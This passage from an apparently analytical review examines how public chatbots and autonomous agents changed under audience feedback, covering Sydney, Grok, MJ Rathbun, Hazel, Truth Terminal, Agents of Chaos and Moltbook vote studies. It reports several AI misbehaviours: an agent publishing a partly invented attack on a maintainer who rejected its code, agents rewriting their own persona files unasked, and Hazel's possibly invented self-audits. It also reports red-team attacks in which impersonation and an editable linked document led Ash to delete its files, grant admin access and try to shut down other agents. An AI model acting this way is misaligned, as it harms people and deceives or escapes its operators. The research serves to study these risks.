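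The size of the limit's own effect is uncertain, because around the same time Microsoft also instructed the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and to refuse to discuss its own existence or sentience. Either instruction would have made another exchange like Roose's less likely, whatever the length of the conversation.

Sydney's hostile tone also seems to predate its public launch. In November 2022, when Microsoft was testing the chatbot in India, a user posted a conversation on a Microsoft support forum in which Sydney called the user "irrelevant and doomed" for wanting to report it. If the post is genuine, Sydney was writing like this before any press coverage. The hostility is therefore much more likely to have come from a tendency in the model or its instructions, which a provocative or very long conversation could bring out, than from an audience that slowly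 trained the chatbot to be hostile.

### When a system reads about itself

Sydney could search the web and find what people had written about it. On 9 February a user, Marvin von Hagen, published its hidden instructions on Twitter. Five days later he asked Sydney for its opinion of him. It ran a search, found the tweet and described him as a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Sydney also accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s, after the agency had published critical coverage of the chatbot.

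A chatbot can react to its own past in this way even if it has no memory of its own, because search results go into its context. The web holds a record of earlier conversations, and any new conversation may load it.

Operators have less control over this route than over the others. Microsoft could end a conversation after five turns, but it could not delete von Hagen's tweet. Similarly, an operator can restore an agent's old persona file and clear its notes, but the articles, screenshots and mocking replies about the agent are still online. The operator can only keep the agent from seeing them, for instance by blocking it from searching for its own name.

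It is harder to tell how much Sydney changed because of what it read. Von Hagen's question invited an opinion, and the page Sydney found described a breach of rules already in its instructions. It would have been useful to show the chatbot the same tweet with another product's name for comparison. If the reply had been just as hostile, the hostility would have come from the topic of leaked instructions and had little to do with Sydney's reputation.

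Reputation can also reach a model through its training. In August 2024 a Twitter user showed that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, could imitate Sydney well enough to write a rant about Roose, probably because its training text included some of the 2023 coverage. Llama could therefore reproduce the persona 18 months after Sydney's maker had tried to remove it. The user had to bring out the imitation, so this does not show that Llama had acquired the persona as its own.

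### Grok and the 16 hours in July 2025

Grok replies publicly when X users tag its account. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 of these conversations from March to early October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts in total. People often asked Grok to settle political arguments, but its posts drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than those of human users in the same conversation. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that the median reply from Grok got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

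Grok can learn little from votes when its audience barely reacts, and the conversation it is answering influences it more. Migliarini and colleagues found that users got past Grok's safety rules without technical skill, by asking it to adopt a persona or by writing in a tone that it then copied.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning software that runs before the language model writes anything. It said outdated code had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds xAI's detail that the update had brought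 back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. In effect, Grok took its tone and some of its views from the people it was answering.

xAI's timeline fits what outsiders saw. xAI dated the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and 16 hours later was about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July. PolitiFact reports that Grok began to condemn Nazism and call its earlier posts an error at around that hour. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

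xAI's explanation is less convincing about the model itself. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But Musk had complained on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", and Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes him writing on 12 July of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying language model, so Musk was blaming the model that xAI had said was not at fault.

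Both explanations could be partly right. Instructions to follow users' posts may have started the episode, while the training data supplied material for the rants. In one exchange described by Maginative, a user asked Grok only to identify a woman in a screenshot, and Grok replied that she was celebrating the deaths of white children in a flood. Copying users' posts would not explain that reply unless other posts in the conversation had made the same claim. Running the same conversations through the model with and without the old instructions would test this, but xAI has not published such a test. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that xAI revealed its system prompts but little about Grok's training data or how it controls the model.

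On the evening of 8 July, Grok attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", but xAI's account involved no change of model. An agent asked why its behaviour has changed will give a plausible answer whether or not it has any information about the cause.

The next version, Grok 4, took in public text in other ways. The Decoder reports that its visible reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts before answering questions about the Middle East, immigration and abortion. By some accounts, it also found the "MechaHitler" meme in a web search and repeated the name as its own. If so, this is the clearest example of the route first seen with Sydney, because 16 hours of posts by one version would have given the next a description of itself.

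### Whether any of this was drift

The usual account of Tay is that trolls taught it to be racist and that it then carried on unprompted. A 2019 article preserved in the AI Incident Database gives this account, with the Gervais reply as its example. Supporting it would require comparing Tay's answers to ordinary users early and late in its 16 hours, and showing that offensive answers not produced by the repeat command became more common. Microsoft may have the records for this comparison but has not released one.

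Screenshots are no substitute because Tay sent so many tweets, about 100 a minute. If only one in a thousand had been offensive by chance from the start, there would have been nearly a hundred offensive tweets by the end, enough for every newspaper article about Tay. People were also looking for the worst ones and sharing them.

Sydney and Grok are no better as examples of drift. Drift has to last, and Sydney's odd behaviour ended with each conversation unless a search brought back some trace of it. Grok changed abruptly after a software update, and xAI said the problem went away when it withdrew the code. XiaoIce did change over several years, but its developers chose the changes. Of these chatbots, only Tay may have carried what the public told it from one conversation into others, and the least is known about how Tay worked.

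These cases became famous because something went wrong suddenly and in public, so they are a poor guide to how often feedback changes a system. The July episode took up about 0.3% of the seven months that Migliarini and colleagues studied, and their averages for the whole period could not show whether Grok's tone changed gradually during the rest of it. Newspapers would hardly have noticed a gradual change, such as a chatbot becoming slightly more flattering each month, because no single reply would stand out enough to share.

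The cases are much better evidence about speed. A motivated crowd can find a weakness in an afternoon and publish instructions within minutes, and text that enters an agent's context can change its next reply. An operator who reviews posts once a day would have missed the whole time Tay was online and most of Grok's 16-hour incident. A fast response matters even more for an agent that keeps notes, because a line that a stranger dictates in the afternoon may be in its memory by the evening.

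## Case reports of agents that run and post by themselves

Several agents with their own blogs or social accounts have attracted enough attention that someone published their files, activity logs or conversations. These records are more informative than screenshots of Tay, but they rarely include dated versions of the persona file, which would show when it changed and who changed it.

### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

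Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it takes part, so in February 2026 Shambaugh closed a proposed change from MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post that blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that some of the details in the post were invented.

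heise's *WTF* quotes the agent's main complaint, which was that its change made the code 36% faster while one of Shambaugh's had managed only 25%. The agent also linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion and added "Judge the code, not the coder", in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. A second blog post listed what the agent had learned, including "Fight back" and the idea that a contributor's history can serve as a weapon. After public criticism, the agent published an apology. The copy in Longterm Wiki opens with "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer".

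Shambaugh later compiled a log of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The log, published on The Shamblog, shows the agent working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published the hostile post eight hours in and the apology later in the same period. Its public tone turned hostile and then conciliatory in less than three days, which is much too fast for the slow kind of drift and better fits the quick route through context.

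The list of lessons could have had a longer-lasting effect. The agent's operator had told it to blog often about its work and reflect on improvements, so within hours of a single rejection it had written down a rule, "Fight back". It is not publicly known whether the agent reread that rule in later sessions. It published no other attacks, although Willison noted that it was still active in other open-source projects after apologising.

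About a week after the hostile post, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement on The Shamblog, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine and used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator scheduled reminders for it to check mentions and answer comments, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

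When the agent reported that people disliked its post, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The agent may have apologized more because of that message than because of its critics. The public reaction was also mixed. In a second post, copied in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments across the internet took the agent's side. The operator's short message is easy to overlook in the public record, where the agent seems to have simply listened to its readers.

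### Who made the persona file combative

The operator also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It began with "Your a scientific programming God!" and included the rules "Don't stand down", "Champion Free Speech" and "Don't be an asshole", so the agent broke one rule while following others. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was compared with the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safety training.

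Shambaugh listed the possible explanations and gave odds for them. The odds are the judgment of one person, who was the target of the attack, but he was unusually open about his reasoning.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence in its favour | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, and the operator had written the combative file | 75%, shared with the next row | Misspelt lines in a human voice; the operator's description of a social experiment | Dated versions of SOUL.md, with the author of each edit |
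| The agent acted alone, and its own edits had made the file combative | Included in the 75% | OpenClaw's invitation to edit the file; lines in an AI style; an operator who could not date two key rules | The same versions, and transcripts of the sessions with the edits |
| The operator directed or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous operator who could send messages throughout and waited six days to come forward | The operator's messages during the 59 hours |
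| A human posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; an estimate that humans produced 54% of activity on Moltbook | The model companies' records of requests |

The activity log is good evidence against a human posing as an agent, because few people work for 59 hours without a break. The agent also published posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession. The log is weaker evidence against an operator who ordered the attack and left the rest to the agent, because the attack took only an hour or two. Shambaugh later conceded in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time.

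*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) uses timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second to argue that three agents on Moltbook were not operated by humans. Timestamps this precise can show that software published a post, but the software's owner may still have suggested the subject.

Shambaugh thinks the most likely explanation is between the two autonomous ones, with the operator writing several lines of the file and the agent adding others. The spelling mistakes suggest a human wrote some lines, since models rarely write "ammendment". The AI style of the remaining lines doesn't show that the agent added them unprompted. Many are variations on OpenClaw's default file, and those about brevity, swearing and "charm over cruelty" closely follow a prompt that OpenClaw has published for users who find their agent dull. The operator could have pasted in that prompt and had the agent rewrite the file.

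Someone could test part of the question by giving the published file and the same rejection to several models a hundred times each, then repeating the test with the default file or without "Don't stand down". If hostile posts appeared only with the combative file, the file would be enough to explain the attack without a secret order. The operator would still have to release the file's edit history to show who wrote it.

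Even proof that the agent edited the file would not show that an audience caused the change. Shambaugh describes the self-editing explanation as a random walk steered by the agent's starting instructions and surroundings. The agent spent some time on Moltbook early on, but nobody has linked a line in its file to anything it read there. Wilson and colleagues cite the case as documented personality drift caused by self-editing, but Shambaugh's second post said only that this was possible and that nobody knew with confidence whether it had happened.

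### Hazel's reports about itself

Hazel, an agent that posts on Moltbook as Hazel_OC, gave a much more detailed account of self-editing. Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month* quotes Hazel as saying it "noticed a line in my SOUL.md that I did not remember writing". Hazel reported that it compared its files at the start of each session and found 14 edits in 30 days. By its account, its human had made two and it had made the other 12, which included rules nobody had requested.

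If the report is accurate, an agent changed its persona file every two and a half days on average without its operator noticing. But the only evidence is the agent's own audit, and a language model can write a convincing audit without comparing the files. Live in the Future acknowledges that nobody outside validated the agent's method.

Hazel later blamed its audience more directly. M-CARE's *Audience-Driven Shell Drift (ADSD)* (2026), a case report in the style of a medical journal, summarises an audit in which Hazel counted 23 edits over four weeks. Hazel attributed 11 to upvotes, five to security problems, four to requests from its human, Ricky, and three to its own reflection. The totals differ from those in the first report, perhaps because the reports cover different periods.

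M-CARE traces the history of one instruction:

- In week 1 it was "Be helpful and accurate."
- In week 2 it became "Have opinions. You are allowed to disagree." An opinionated post had just scored three times Hazel's average.
- In week 3 a popular rant against flattery led to "Be genuinely helpful, not performatively helpful."
- In week 4 Hazel added an instruction in Chinese to write in a gentle, cute style, because posts in two languages had drawn 40% more comments.

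The week 2 and week 3 lines are almost word for word in the default SOUL.md that OpenClaw supplied in early 2026, and MJ Rathbun's file has versions of both. Unless Ricky began with a different file, Hazel probably had these instructions from its first day and later credited its readers with inspiring them. The Chinese line is not in the default file, so it could be a real edit, but only Hazel's own account connects it to the comments. If that account were accurate, it would be the best evidence anywhere of audience capture written into a persona file.

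M-CARE considers this one of the best-supported cases in its series because a version-control system such as git objectively records what changed and when. However, readers have only Hazel's description of the git history. Even the history itself would show only that a line changed on a certain day, and the reason for the change is Hazel's interpretation. Another agent's session log, kept by ChatBotKit, lists the post with 439 upvotes, so there is at least outside evidence that the post existed.

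In the week of 9 to 15 March 2026, Hazel published a post about following every instruction for 30 days and seeing its human's satisfaction fall by 18%. Another of its posts that week gives a reason to doubt such reports. *Moltbook Weekly Report* (2026) lists the title as "Agents cite 30-day experiments that happened inside 8 seconds of compute," and the rest of the title describes these posts as fiction. Hazel wrote 49 of the 70 posts the report tracked that week.

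Confessions with precise numbers were evidently popular on Moltbook, so votes may have shaped what Hazel reported about its persona without changing the persona itself. If an agent learns that stories of drift are popular, it will post more of them, and a reader who counts the stories will conclude that drift is common.

Another of Hazel's reported results, if true, would weaken its claim that votes shaped it. *The 83% Question* (2026), a post on the blog of an agent called Tom, reports that Hazel gave its 50 most popular posts to a model with no persona or memory, which reproduced 83% of them. Hazel concluded that most of its writing was already latent in the model. But the model apparently had access to the posts, so it may have copied them.

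*Survival Rate* reports Hazel's finding that only eight of its 73 recorded fixes to its own behaviour still worked after 30 days. The others remained in the file but no longer affected what it did. This finding is as unverified as the rest, but it suggests a gap in the argument, because even a complete history of SOUL.md would show only how the instructions changed. Someone would still have to check whether the agent followed them.

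### Truth Terminal and its operator

Truth Terminal is older than OpenClaw and has had a much larger human audience. It first posted on X on 17 June 2024 and had almost 250,000 followers by October 2025, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). Traders created joke cryptocurrencies from its posts, and one was briefly worth more than $1 billion. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus.

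Ayrey's account of Truth Terminal gives more weight to the training data and his choice of what to publish than to audience capture, despite the many followers and the money involved. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he said that about 500 megabytes of text had been enough for the model to absorb his way of seeing the world. The first time he turned it on, it talked like him and said it did not want him to delete it. These traits were present before the public had seen any of its posts. Pirate Wires' *Slop World* likewise attributes Truth Terminal's fixations and values to Ayrey's training and to the internet culture of the early 2000s.

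Ayrey told Agnew that he picks among several possible continuations that Truth Terminal produces, looking for novelty, and has the model continue from the ones he picks. This contradicts IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, which says that Truth Terminal runs its account without human involvement. Because Ayrey chooses among the outputs, the public has seen a selection made by someone who also knew what had become popular.

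Selection like this can change a feed a lot while the model stays the same. Suppose Tern's drafts have a mean clickbait score of 20, with a standard deviation of 5. If its operator published every draft, the posts would average 20. If the operator always published the highest-scoring of five drafts, they would average about 26. If the operator then started favoring the kinds of drafts that got more likes, the published persona would drift month by month even though the distribution of drafts stayed the same. An observer would need the rejected drafts as well as the posts to detect this.

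Truth Terminal also influenced people. Ayrey said its humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf, and traders made it rich by turning its jokes into coins. By October 2025, its stated goals included investing in stocks and property. Those goals may have come from the money, from people talking to it about money, or from its original training. Comparing its answers to the same questions in June 2024 and a year later would have helped to separate these explanations, but none of the accounts includes such a comparison.

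### Changes without any votes

In a smaller case, a posting agent changed quickly even though its audience had no visible effect on it. In July 2024, Lewis created a character on Butterflies, a social network for AI characters, and designed it to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. At first it posted pictures of a brooding metal figure in a beret. Within hours it had become a standard science-fiction villain that wanted to destroy cities. It ignored other characters' replies to its posts, as well as Lewis's correction when it failed to write a simple program. The character had moved towards a familiar story in the model's training data, as one would expect of an attractor.

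Agents can also pick up topics from other agents' posts. On Moltbook, an agent called eudaemon_0 wrote about sincerity using the Islamic concepts of *ikhlas* and *riya*. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* connects this to AI-Noon, an agent that reminds its user of prayer times and had begun to write like a Muslim jurist. Eudaemon_0 apparently borrowed the concepts from what it had read. It also campaigned against agents that upvoted automatically, but posts seemed to have only one or two upvotes each at the time, so it may have been wrong about the votes. The borrowing changed eudaemon_0's topic and vocabulary, but there is no sign that it behaved more or less sincerely afterwards.

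### When other people's messages reach the files

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that outsiders can change an agent's stored files. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tested six OpenClaw agents by deliberately trying to cause trouble. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had email, a Discord server and permission to edit all their own files, including their operating instructions. OpenClaw advises against giving strangers this kind of access, so the agents were easier to influence than carefully configured ones would be.

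A person could change an agent's memory just by asking. When a researcher who did not own the agents Doug and Mira asked them to remember their conversations, each agent created a file about the researcher and added to it after every exchange, without telling its owner. There is no evidence that either agent's persona changed.

Another episode is closer to ordinary audience feedback because it began with a complaint about a public post. An agent called Ash had published an account of its week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, objected in a Discord channel and rejected each remedy as too little. Ash removed names and research details from its memory files, then agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still answered each time someone new spoke to it.

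Ash did refuse to delete its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that losing its memory would not end its identity. It also insisted for more than an hour that it would leave the server, but immediately agreed to stay when its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash. That message reversed its promise to leave, but the earlier deletions had changed what Ash would read in later sessions.

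An impostor did more damage in a single conversation. When someone in a channel changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected the change because the account number stayed the same. But in a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier attempt, it accepted the name. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted its memory and character files, changed its own name and gave the impostor administrative access. A person chose these changes, so this was sabotage rather than drift, but an operator who saw only the new persona might not be able to tell.

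The most instructive attack used a document outside the agent's files. A researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for the Discord server and store a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time and added "holidays" with special rules. One holiday called for pirate jargon and other speaking styles, which would affect only tone. Another called for tricking other agents into shutting down, and Ash tried. At first, Ash refused such instructions about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied every time. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

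An operator who compared versions of Ash's memory file would have found nothing new after the link first appeared, because only the text behind the link had changed. Monitoring an agent's files therefore has to include any outside page that the files contain instructions to follow.

Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 707 edits to text files by Ash, Doug and Mira in 335 sessions over 22 days. Of these, 71 were to MEMORY.md, or about one change to long-term memory in every five sessions. Most of the 707 edits were to other material, such as daily logs, task lists and research essays, so the total is a poor measure of how often an agent's character changed.

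### Possibility without a rate

The conversation logs that Shapira and colleagues published show beyond reasonable doubt that outsiders' messages can change an agent's memory, its rules and what it does next. The MJ Rathbun case makes it likely that an agent can respond to a rejection with a public attack that nobody ordered. The evidence that votes gradually change a persona over weeks is much weaker, because it rests largely on Hazel's descriptions of its own files. None of these agents took the same test of its values before and after months of feedback.

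The number of reported cases is almost useless for estimating how common such changes are. A single genuine case of audience capture among Moltbook's roughly 185,000 active agents would mean a rate of at least 1 in 185,000, but the real rate could be 1 in 10 if operators rarely look for it and agents rarely report it. As with Tay and Grok, which cases became known depended on publicity. MJ Rathbun's target had a blog, and Hazel's posts were popular.

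Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one successful attempt is enough to show a weakness. They state that they did not try to estimate failure rates, and they did not record every failed attempt. Dividing their successes by their reported attempts would therefore make the agents seem more easily influenced than they were.

Even a full history of one agent may not be typical of other runs with the same setup. In a simulation described in *MicroVerse* (2026), a character with the same starting profile died early in six of nine runs, and in another run the character's identity was revised five times. If someone had published only the run with the five revisions, the profile would have looked highly unstable. To estimate how often such changes happen, researchers need to choose a group of agents before anyone knows how they will turn out, and count the uneventful ones too.

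## What the records of Moltbook show about feedback and change

Researchers could download posts, scores and profiles from across Moltbook, so its records include agents to which little happened, while published cases tend to involve agents that did something dramatic. Two groups used records from early 2026 to study whether votes change what an agent writes, and they reached opposite conclusions.

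*MoltNet* reports that most agents' posts became less like their stated personas after their most popular post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports that votes made no measurable difference to what agents posted next. Both studies cover Moltbook's first weeks and use the same embedding model, so their results probably differ because they compared different things.

### Before and after the most popular post

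MoltNet covers about a million posts by 148,335 agents, published between 27 January and 28 February 2026. It treats the description in an agent's public profile as its persona and the agent's highest-scoring post (upvotes minus downvotes) as the moment of reward. It then measures the cosine similarity between embeddings of the description and the posts, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

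The analysis averaged the similarity of each agent's posts, separately for those before and after the rewarded one. It covered the 9,214 agents that had a description of at least 50 characters, three or more posts and at least one positive score. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71.0% of the agents. A fall was especially common among agents with the highest-scoring posts.

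### Moving towards what earned votes

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tests something narrower, namely whether an agent's next posts resemble the ones that earned it votes. The measure, called net progress, works as follows:

1. Put an agent's posts in order of time and divide them into groups of ten.
2. In one group, pick the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest.
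3. Average the embeddings of the three high-scoring posts, the three low-scoring posts, the whole group, and the next group of ten.
4. Calculate how the agent's distance from its high-scoring posts changes between this group and the next, and do the same for its low-scoring posts. Distance is one minus cosine similarity.
5. Subtract the change for the high-scoring posts from the change for the low-scoring posts.

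A positive result means that the agent has moved towards what readers liked and away from what they didn't.

Suppose Tern, the invented weather agent, writes about only two subjects. A post about sensors has the embedding (1, 0), and a post about whether agents persist between sessions has the embedding (0, 1). Tern writes five of each, so the average embedding of the ten posts is (0.5, 0.5). The three highest-scoring posts are all about persistence, and the three lowest-scoring are all about sensors. Tern's next ten posts are all about persistence.

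| | This group of ten | Next group of ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the high-scoring posts | 0.29 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Distance from the low-scoring posts | 0.29 | 1 | +0.71 |

Net progress is 0.71 − (−0.29) = 1.00. To test whether this result was related to the votes, the researchers shuffled the scores among the ten posts and recalculated net progress. Shuffled scores give an average net progress of zero, and only one shuffle in 42 would give Tern a value as high as 1.00. A single agent could still reach that value by chance, but if many agents were following their votes, their real values would be clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

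Across all the agents with enough posts, net progress centred on zero, and its distribution nearly matched the one from shuffled data. As a check on style, the researchers also compared short sequences of words instead of embeddings and found the same result.

| | *MoltNet* | *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of data | 28 February | 8 February |
| Later posts compared with | The agent's profile | The agent's own high- and low-scoring posts |
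| Check against chance | None for the change after the top post | Shuffled scores |
| Result | Less similar to the profile | No movement towards high-scoring posts |

Both results could be correct. An agent may move away from its profile for reasons unrelated to votes, and the shuffling in the second study removes those reasons.

### Other explanations for the MoltNet result

MoltNet has no comparison group of agents that received no votes. It also has no placebo date, which is an arbitrary dividing point such as a randomly chosen post from each agent's history. If similarity fell just as much after a random post, the votes would not be the cause.

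Similarity is likely to fall after any date, regardless of votes. Among agents active for at least a week, *MoltNet* found that the average similarity of everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 at the end of the first day to 0.476 at the end of the seventh, in a calculation that did not consider votes. An agent whose profile mentions helping with a bakery will probably introduce itself as the bakery's agent and then write about something else, which is hardly a loss of persona. *The Lobster Tank*, an analysis of 199,879 Moltbook posts from 23 days, found that 31% of posts in the first three days mentioned "my human", compared with under 12% by the second week.

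The greater fall among agents with very popular posts may have a similar explanation. If those posts came early, the agents had more time afterwards to change the subject. MoltNet could have tested this by comparing them with unrewarded agents of the same age.

Spam is another problem. Many agents posted short, machine-readable instructions to create tokens under a scheme called mbc-20, and these made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset. On 9 February there were 356,389 of them, 96.0% of that day's posts. The researchers excluded communities devoted to such tokens when they studied social norms, but they mention no such exclusion for the persona comparison of 9,214 agents.

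It would not take much spam to produce this result. If ordinary posts kept a similarity of 0.345 throughout and token posts scored 0.05, an agent's average would fall to 0.256 once 30% of its later posts were about tokens. The other study largely avoided this problem because its data end the day before the large burst of token posts and exclude any post repeated more than 1,000 times.

The scale of the similarity scores is also puzzling. MoltNet estimates a chance baseline by pairing agents' posts and comments with the profiles of random other agents, which gives a median similarity of 0.4907. The agents' average similarity to their own profiles was well below that, at 0.345, even before the rewarded post. Taken literally, this means their posts resembled a random agent's profile more than their own.

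The researchers may have converted some of the scores from a scale of −1 to 1 into a scale of 0 to 1. A value of 0.4907 would then correspond to an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.02, which is plausible for unrelated texts. But the first-day average of 0.509 would be only 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with 0.345. Corrected scores could still show a fall, since the before and after figures presumably share a scale, but the size of the fall is difficult to interpret until someone recalculates it.

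Even on a consistent scale, an agent's profile is a poor guide to what it posts. Only 5.83% of posts were more similar to the agent's own profile than 95% of random pairings were, when chance alone would give 5%. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that 62.0% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology and that 97.9% never posted in a community matching their profile. A line such as "a helpful AI assistant" gives an agent almost nothing specific to drift away from. The persona file might contain much more, but none of these studies had access to it.

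MoltNet also reports that popular agents posted more after their best-received post. Among the agents with the most karma, about 60% of posts came after the best-received one, and the share fell to about 35% towards the middle of the ranking. A share above half could just mean that the best-received post came early. Karma was also a poor measure of popularity. *The Lobster Tank* lists an account with 235,871 karma but only 53 upvotes on its posts, apparently because someone had exploited a flaw in the voting system.

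### What the null result could have missed

The net progress test is better designed, but it depends on votes that distinguish one post from another. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 53.9% received no upvotes and 99.1% no downvotes. At those rates, about five posts in a group of ten would have no upvotes, and the "worst" three would be an arbitrary choice among them. If nine posts had a score of zero, two of the "best" three would be arbitrary too, and an agent that followed its votes perfectly would look much like one that ignored them.

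The agents may not have looked at the votes on their posts. Agents download a checklist from Moltbook at each heartbeat, and until about 1 March the checklist had no step for checking reactions to their own posts. The notification step that Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents followed was evidently added later. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads.

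This also counts against MoltNet's explanation, because an agent that never saw its score could not have changed in response to it. Such an agent would have learned little from the replies either. The median first comment arrived 55 seconds after a post, and a program trained to classify arguments found no connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered.

By contrast, agents changed quickly when Moltbook rewrote the checklist. The version from about 1 March included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and average daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change and no control group, so they can't attribute the whole fall to that instruction. But a file that thousands of agents download and follow influences them much more directly than a vote count does. An operator who notices a sudden change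 in an agent's habits should therefore check whether the site has changed its instructions.

The null result also covers a short period, so it would miss slow change over several months. Measuring net progress requires at least 20 posts per agent, but the average author in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* wrote 7.5 in the twelve days before the data end. The test therefore excluded most agents, and those it included must have posted often.

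The embeddings are another limitation because they reflect a text's topic much more closely than what its author would do. Neither study could have detected a change like Tern's unchecked temperature record, which didn't change the topic or wording.

Averages can also hide exceptions. If one agent in a hundred kept a list of its scores and wrote more of whatever did well, as Hazel claimed to do, the overall distribution would barely change. The researchers could test how sensitive their measure is by replacing some of an agent's next ten posts with close copies of its best-scoring ones and counting how many replacements it takes before net progress rises above the shuffled results.

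The study also found that after agents commented on a post, their next 20 posts were no more similar to it than to a random post from the same day. Between the early and late halves of each agent's history, most changes were modest and went in no common direction. The most active agents changed least, though averages over more posts vary less anyway. These results fit the inertia expected from experiments on learning from scores, but they don't show its cause, which could be the model, the persona file or a person repeating the same request.

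### How many of the agents were acting alone

If a person tells an agent what to post, a change of subject after a popular post may be the person's decision. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate such agents from autonomous ones by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person will send requests at irregular times.

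Ning Li classed agents by the coefficient of variation of their posting intervals, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by the average interval. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in Moltbook's first two weeks, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of authors had posted too rarely to classify.

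Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after a security breach on 31 January, and every agent needed a new key before it could post again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Ning Li takes this as confirmation that irregular timing indicates human involvement, since agents with an attentive human would get their keys soonest.

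The cut-offs are hard to defend, though. An agent that wakes every four hours doesn't necessarily post each time. If it posts at random with the same probability at every check, it needs to post at more than three-quarters of them to get a value below 0.5. An agent that acts alone but posts only when it has something to say will usually not be classified as autonomous.

The outage may have distorted the results. If an agent posts every four hours for 20 intervals and then has one 48-hour gap because the site is down, the coefficient of variation of its intervals is about 1.5. It would then count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule, unless Ning Li excluded the outage. Agents did look much more regular over a shorter period, with 39.3% in the autonomous group in the last four days of the data, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks.

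Irregular timing isn't a reliable sign of a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still posting or commenting at the end of their study and found irregular timing in 99 of them. But these agents worked in rapid bursts with long pauses, and 26% of the intervals between their actions were shorter than a second, too short for a human.

The 15.3% is therefore best understood as the share of agents that posted at regular intervals. The share that acted without human requests could be much higher. Still, the breach provided firm evidence that people were heavily involved. It revealed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million registered agents, and that anyone with access to the exposed database could post as any agent. Ning Li traced six widely reported phenomena, including talk of consciousness and a lobster religion, and found that none had clearly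 started with an agent in the autonomous group.

Neither study of votes separated posts that an agent wrote on schedule from posts that someone had requested. When an operator requests some of an agent's posts, a change after votes could be the operator's response rather than the agent's, and a lack of change could mean only that the operator kept requesting the same thing.

### What voters rewarded

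Even a diligent agent would have found it hard to learn from Moltbook's votes. *The Lobster Tank* reports that posts under 50 characters averaged 1.5 upvotes and posts over 2,000 characters averaged 6.9, while posts with computer code averaged 5.8 and posts without it 3.6. But in the larger dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues, the correlation between a post's word count and its upvotes was only 0.063, so length accounted for about 0.4% of the variation. An agent comparing ten of its own posts would often draw the wrong conclusion about what earns upvotes.

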